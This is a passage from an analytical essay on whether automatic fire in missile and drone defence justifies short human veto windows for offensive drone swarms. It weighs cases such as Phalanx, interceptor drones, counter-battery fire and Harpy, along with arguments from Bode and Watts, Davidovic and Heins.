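Step 1 is true, although some crews, such as those of the C-RAM guns in Baghdad, approved each shot even when they had only seconds to decide. Bode and Watts dispute step 2, but most people accept automatic fire at an incoming missile. Step 4 requires only that people be consistent. The argument therefore depends mainly on step 3, the claim that the two cases are alike.

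*Increasing complexity* (2023), a report from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes three features that made older defensive systems easier to control. The user knew roughly where the weapon would apply force. The user was present, and could notice changes and switch the weapon off. The targets were simple, such as shells and missiles in the sky.

These features help explain why people could trust the weapon, but they don't concern time. People could not wait because the attack was so fast. Anyone who wants a short veto window for a swarm needs both a reason to trust its choice of target and a reason not to wait.

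### Four weapons between defence and attack

Some weapons share only part of what makes automatic missile defence acceptable, which helps to show which differences matter.

| Weapon and use | What limits the time | What it targets | Can the operator wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx against a small boat | The boat's approach | A boat, usually with people aboard | Often for a minute or two |
| Interceptor drones against attacking drones | The attackers' speed and number | Uncrewed aircraft | Briefly, and interceptors can launch before the decision |
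| Artillery fire at a mortar that radar has located | How fast the mortar fires and how soon its crew leave | The mortar and its crew | Yes, but more bombs may land |
| Harpy against a radar | Harpy's fuel, and the chance that the radar switches off | A radar transmitter | Harpy can wait, but no operator has to approve the attack |

Suppose a speedboat approaches a warship at 20 metres per second. If it comes within Phalanx's range at 3.2 km and the crew must stop it by 500 metres, they have 135 seconds. A missile flying at 300 metres per second would cover the same distance in nine seconds. The crew can use the extra time to radio the boat or fire a warning shot, and they have more reason to be careful because the boat may carry fishermen. A short veto window justified against the missile is therefore not justified against the boat, even though the gun is defending the ship in both cases.

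Some guns that defend ships against missiles can also fire at people on land. Bode and Watts quote the Russian state exporter's description of one close-in gun, the AK-630M-2, which lists "open enemy manpower and firing points on the shore" among its targets. The gun's success against missiles would not justify letting it choose which people on shore to shoot.

Interceptor drones are a much better candidate for firing by default. Suppose a drone flying at 50 metres per second is 5 km from a base, and the defenders need to hit it at least 1 km away. It reaches that point in 80 seconds. An interceptor flying at 80 metres per second takes 12.5 seconds to get there, which leaves 67.5 seconds for tracking and deciding. That is plenty for one drone, but if 30 arrive together, a single operator has just over two seconds for each.

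Unlike a shell, an interceptor drone can take off while the crew are still deciding and turn back if they find a mistake. If friendly aircraft stay out of the area, the only loss from a mistaken interception would probably be a drone. The case for firing by default is therefore strong here, even if the interceptors form a swarm.

The US Marine Corps is buying equipment for this kind of defence. Defense One reports that in March 2025 Anduril won a $200 million contract to add autonomy and a small hunter drone to the Marines' mobile air defence system. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports that in July 2026 the Marines selected Bullfrog, which tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. A system that aims automatically may still require a person to approve the shot.

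Firing back at a mortar is harder to justify, although the defenders have little time. Radar can trace a mortar bomb's path back to where it was fired. Suppose a mortar crew fires 12 bombs, one every five seconds, and then leaves. If the defenders' artillery fires ten seconds after the first bomb and its shells take 20 seconds to arrive, they can stop the crew from firing up to six of the bombs. Every further ten seconds of checking lets the crew fire two more.

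A C-RAM crew shooting at an incoming mortar bomb mainly need to know that the airspace is clear, while gunners shooting back at the mortar need to know who is on the ground near it, several kilometres away. The radar shows where the mortar is, but not whether it stands in an empty field or a school playground. The same radar may therefore support automatic fire at the bomb but not at the mortar, unless somebody already knows that the area is empty.

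With Harpy, identification is easier but there is usually less urgency. An enemy radar gives off a signal that few civilian objects would match. However, the signal does not show who is nearby, and *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) mentions worries that Harpy cannot assess the harm to them. If Harpy has a link to an operator, it can circle while the operator checks the target. An enemy radar guiding missiles towards friendly aircraft may be too urgent a threat to wait for that check, but one that is only scanning the sky usually is not.

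Harpy is also a weak precedent because, according to Bode and Watts's *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), it is not known whether forces have used systems like it in autonomous mode.

These cases suggest that a short window with firing by default is justified only if waiting risks serious harm that the operator cannot avoid by deciding earlier. The weapon must also be able to determine, in the time available, that the target is valid and that firing will not do excessive harm to others. The speedboat usually fails the first condition and the mortar the second. A swarm attacking a rocket launcher that is about to fire from open country could meet both conditions, but a swarm attacking a truck parked beside houses meets neither.

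### An enemy at machine speed

Supporters of faster attacks often argue that the enemy will leave them no choice. In *Letting Go of the Loop*, a student paper written at the Naval War College, US Air Force Major Heins (2018) warned that an adversary might automate killing to act faster than American forces could react. The United States would then have to do the same or risk losing the engagement.

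This is a strong argument when two swarms fight each other. Suppose two evenly matched sides have 20 drones each, and each drone destroys an enemy drone every 50 seconds on average. If one side holds fire for ten seconds while a supervisor checks the targets, it loses four drones. Under the standard equations for such a duel, it then loses its remaining 16, while the enemy has 12 left.

But the targets in that fight are armed drones in the air, as they are for an interceptor defending a base. A commander could also authorise the fight beforehand, for example by allowing the swarm to attack any drone in a cleared block of airspace for ten minutes.

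The enemy's speed matters much less when the target is a supply truck. If enemy software can choose a target in one second and an American supervisor takes a minute, the truck survives 59 seconds longer than it would if the Americans matched that speed. That delay matters only if the truck can escape or do harm in the meantime.

If an army has hundreds of targets to check and might fall behind by spending a minute on each, it can add supervisors instead of shortening each check. Ten people who each spend a minute on a target can check 600 an hour, as many as one person who spends six seconds on each. This requires more trained staff and communications capacity, which may be scarce in war, but the enemy does not force the army to use a six-second window.

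The pressure can also come from an army's own software. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An army can slow down its own software.

### Destroying launchers as a form of defence

Another argument is that destroying a rocket launcher protects a town just as shooting down the rockets does, and may save many interceptors. If a defender may fire automatically at the rockets, it seems odd to require a slow human decision before attacking the launcher.

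This is largely right for a launcher that is about to fire, as long as the drone can recognise the launch preparations and whatever is around the launcher.

An attacker can describe almost any target as a threat to be stopped in advance. Destroying a lorry that carries rockets protects the town they would hit, as does destroying the factory that makes them. But the lorry may be hours from the launcher, and the factory's next rockets may be months from use, so there is more time to check the target than there is with an incoming rocket. These targets are also harder to tell from civilian ones, since a lorry full of rockets may look like one full of vegetables. For both reasons, a protective purpose can justify the attack without justifying a ten-second veto window.

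### The lives that slow review can cost

Waiting for human review can also get people on the attacker's own side killed. Suppose a machine gun has pinned down a platoon, and a drone overhead has found the gun. If a distant headquarters takes five minutes to approve the strike, the delay may kill soldiers who would have lived if the drone had fired by default.

Much of the delay in approving a strike may come from passing the request up the chain of command rather than from judging the target. If the platoon leader could approve the strike, the decision might take 20 seconds, and the drone would still hold fire if no answer came. Where even 20 seconds is too long, the case for firing by default depends on the default-action rule, under which the people a mistaken strike would kill also count.

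Human judgement on the spot can fail too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement. He authorised them to fire. They shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

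Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sensor feeds might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less ambiguity.

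His own mistake does not show that a person would do better than a machine, and his claim that more data and computing power cannot close the gap is a prediction. But the difference between the sky and a street is a good reason not to treat accuracy in air defence as evidence of accuracy on the ground.

### If a human veto adds little safety

Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, questions whether human control makes AI weapons safer. If she is right, a longer veto window may lead to more deaths without preventing many mistakes.

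One of Davidovic's examples is CODE, an American research programme in which one person supervises a group of drones. On a search-and-destroy mission, that person draws a box around the search area, confirms each target and accepts the plan of attack. Davidovic argues that some weapons will work better without such checks, because they act too fast or share too much information for a person to follow. If so, the checks are hard to justify on grounds of safety.

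She also thinks testing can make the control illusory. Developers test such a weapon with its operators, and when the operators wrongly reject the software's advice, the developers change what the screen shows. In her example, testers distrust a correct identification whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers remove the misleading information, and the testers then agree with the software more often. It is doubtful that the testers still exercise much control.

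This is a serious objection to relying on a supervisor who sees only what the software provides, but a less persuasive reason to have no supervisor at all. The information that misled the testers might, in another case, have alerted them to a real school bus. A supervisor with a separate video feed and time to watch it could catch mistakes that one with an edited display and ten seconds would miss.

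Davidovic's argument also weakens the case from precedent. If a brief veto adds little safety, supporters of a swarm cannot reassure people by citing the veto. They have to show that the swarm is safe enough with no supervisor. For a gun firing at missiles over open water, the target's speed and path provide much of that assurance, but a swarm searching for trucks has no equivalent.

Her last argument is more about morality than safety. She thinks that, if the data are equally good, choosing one target is not significantly different morally from drawing a box and describing the targets inside it. She imagines an automatic base-defence system that looks for people who wear enemy uniform, carry rocket launchers and are approaching the base.

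The proviso is hard to meet in an attack. Approaching a defended base is evidence of hostile intent, but a drone searching the countryside has no such evidence about the objects it finds. A target description written before launch also cannot account for a bus that arrives 20 minutes later. Davidovic accepts that a person should confirm each target if that makes the system safer, so much of her disagreement with supporters of human control would depend on test results.

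### The same record as a warning

Bode and Watts draw the opposite lesson from air defence. Armed forces have come to accept a small human role there without openly debating it. Bode and Watts call this role a norm, meaning a shared understanding of what is appropriate that guides behaviour. At least 89 states operate air defence systems, and they fear that the norm will undermine efforts to write meaningful human control into law.

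Showing that the norm has spread to attack would require evidence from attacking weapons. For example, armed forces might field such weapons with the same brief vetoes, or officials might cite air defence when deciding how much control an attack requires. American officials provided some evidence of the second kind in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. They cited Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis as cases where less human involvement may be more appropriate, and expected more such cases. But the paper did not set the rules for any attacking weapon.

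The 2021 study covers only air defence. Its catalogue of 28 systems mainly shows what the equipment can do, and its five case studies are all disasters, so they show how supervision fails but not how often. Practice also differs between countries. The study quotes Lord Astor of Hever, who told the British Parliament in 2014 that a human had to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. Bode and Watts could reply that approval given in seconds is little better than a veto, but an official requirement for approval is still evidence against a shared norm of firing by default.

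Their 2023 study catalogued 24 loitering munitions, which are weapons used for attack. Makers advertise most of these as needing an operator to authorise the strike and letting the operator call it off if conditions change. Bode and Watts ask states to keep and strengthen "the current standard of real-time, direct human assessment". If that is the current standard, firing by default after a short veto window has not yet become normal in attack, at least officially.

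They still think the quality of control has fallen, because weapons that search larger areas for longer make it less predictable where, when and whom they will strike. That concern is reasonable, but it is about the loitering munitions themselves and does not show that air defence caused the change. Advertisements are also weak evidence of what happens in combat. The 2021 study quotes a warning that defence companies emphasise autonomy when selling their products and play it down before bodies such as the United Nations.

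Some forces may already have attacked without human approval. Just Security describes a 2021 UN report on the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which reportedly hunted convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, but its maker disputes this. In this case, as in the later attacks in Ukraine, the lack of human control seems more likely to have resulted from the missing data link than from habits learned in air defence.

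Bode and Watts make a stronger case that human control is weak in air defence than that a norm is spreading from defence to attack. But their warning does not depend on the norm, because people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it, whether it is a Patriot battery or a swarm. Air defence crews have made fatal mistakes even with fairly distinctive targets and a known place to defend. A swarm's supervisor, with the same few seconds and more ambiguous targets, would probably do worse. Live video and drones that can circle would help little without time to use them.

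### Starting with defence in order to reach attack

Technology for automatic fire has already moved from air defence into other weapons. CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, traces part of this history to SAGE, an early American computer network for air defence. At first, operators ordered weapons to engage, but SAGE could later send updates to the "shooters" without a person in between. The Navy began work on a smaller version for its ships in 1956. As computers shrank, the armed forces added autonomy to many other weapons and munitions.

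Heins recommended following a similar path on purpose. He wrote that a defensive focus "at least at first, will be more politically palatable" and would help develop the technology for offensive weapons. In his example, a swarm that protects the approaches to an American aircraft carrier could, with minimal reprogramming, disrupt flights from an enemy carrier. By then its main functions would have been tested in combat, and commanders would have learned to trust it.

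He is partly right about the technology, since software that keeps drones in formation or stops them colliding should work in attack as well as defence. His carrier example also helps his argument because both swarms would operate at sea, where there are few civilians. But a record of recognising drones in the sky would not show that a swarm could distinguish military trucks from civilian ones in a town.

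The political part of the plan is more troubling. If voters accept automatic weapons because they shoot down missiles, they have not also accepted weapons that find and attack people or vehicles. A government that relied on their acceptance of missile defence would avoid the debate that Bode and Watts say never took place over air defence. Heins was open about the plan, but voters who heard only about the defensive stage would not know what they would later be asked to support.

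His paper shows that at least one officer proposed using defence as a route to attack, but it states his personal views and is not evidence that the Pentagon adopted them. A more recent change could make the route easier. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for both offensive and defensive uncrewed systems. This may help designs and software move between the two, but the rules for human control will not necessarily move with them.

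Heins also recommended that the United States support an international ban on offensive autonomous weapons. He wanted research applicable to both defence and attack to continue, so that American forces would have something in reserve if an enemy broke the ban. But a rival could not easily tell such a reserve from preparations to attack, especially if it needed only minimal reprogramming to be used offensively. The rival would then have a reason to build a reserve of its own.
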